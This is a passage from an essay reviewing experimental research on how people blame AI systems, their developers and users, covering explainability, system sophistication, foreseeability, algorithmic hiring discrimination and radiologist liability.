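Some researchers have expected explanations to reduce the blame that falls on developers. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that we blame those who act for bad reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may itself seem blameworthy. If so, more of the blame would stay with the people behind the system when it is opaque.

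Three of the same researchers tested this in 2023, in three studies with 1,153 participants who read about harm done by AI systems. Whether a system could explain itself made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People blamed developers and users more when they thought the outcome was unfair or harmful. This counts against the idea that the public excuses developers because their systems are opaque, though one sentence in a short scenario may be too little to affect how people assign blame.

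A system's sophistication seems to matter more. In 2021 Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart told 347 participants about an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertilizer. The more advanced the system sounded, the more willing participants were to say it knew of the risk, and the more blame they shifted to it from its user. Kneer and Markus Christen later found something similar in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants partly excused the humans involved, and many held the weapon morally responsible.

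The best-known evidence on foreseeability comes from stories without AI. Rane cites a 2008 study by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon, who found that people assign more blame for an outcome when it was more foreseeable. She also describes research on teams of humans and robots, in which people held a robot more accountable, and its human teammate less, when the robot acted unexpectedly. Together with the 2023 studies, this suggests that people excuse someone for what she could not expect, but do not excuse her merely because she cannot explain her machine. The robot finding may not apply to developers, because the teammate had not designed the robot.

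People seem to judge companies less harshly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that participants were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination and less likely to hold the company legally liable for it. The rejected women lose the same jobs in both cases, but participants reacted less strongly because they saw less prejudice in an algorithm. This resembles the problem Bathaee raises about proving discriminatory purpose.

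In a 2025 study of a case like that of Lang and colleagues' radiologist, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed version, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, but only 50% did if the system had also missed it. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the system was wrong. Jurors would apparently be more sympathetic to a radiologist who defers to a mistaken system than to one who overrules a correct system.

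These results help predict what jurors will do, but they don't establish who is to blame. People in such experiments judge with hindsight, and many also blame the machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls blaming present machines absurd, because there is no point in holding something responsible if praise and punishment cannot affect it. If popular judgment determined who is responsible, the story of the autonomous weapon would contain no responsibility gap, because the weapon would be to blame.
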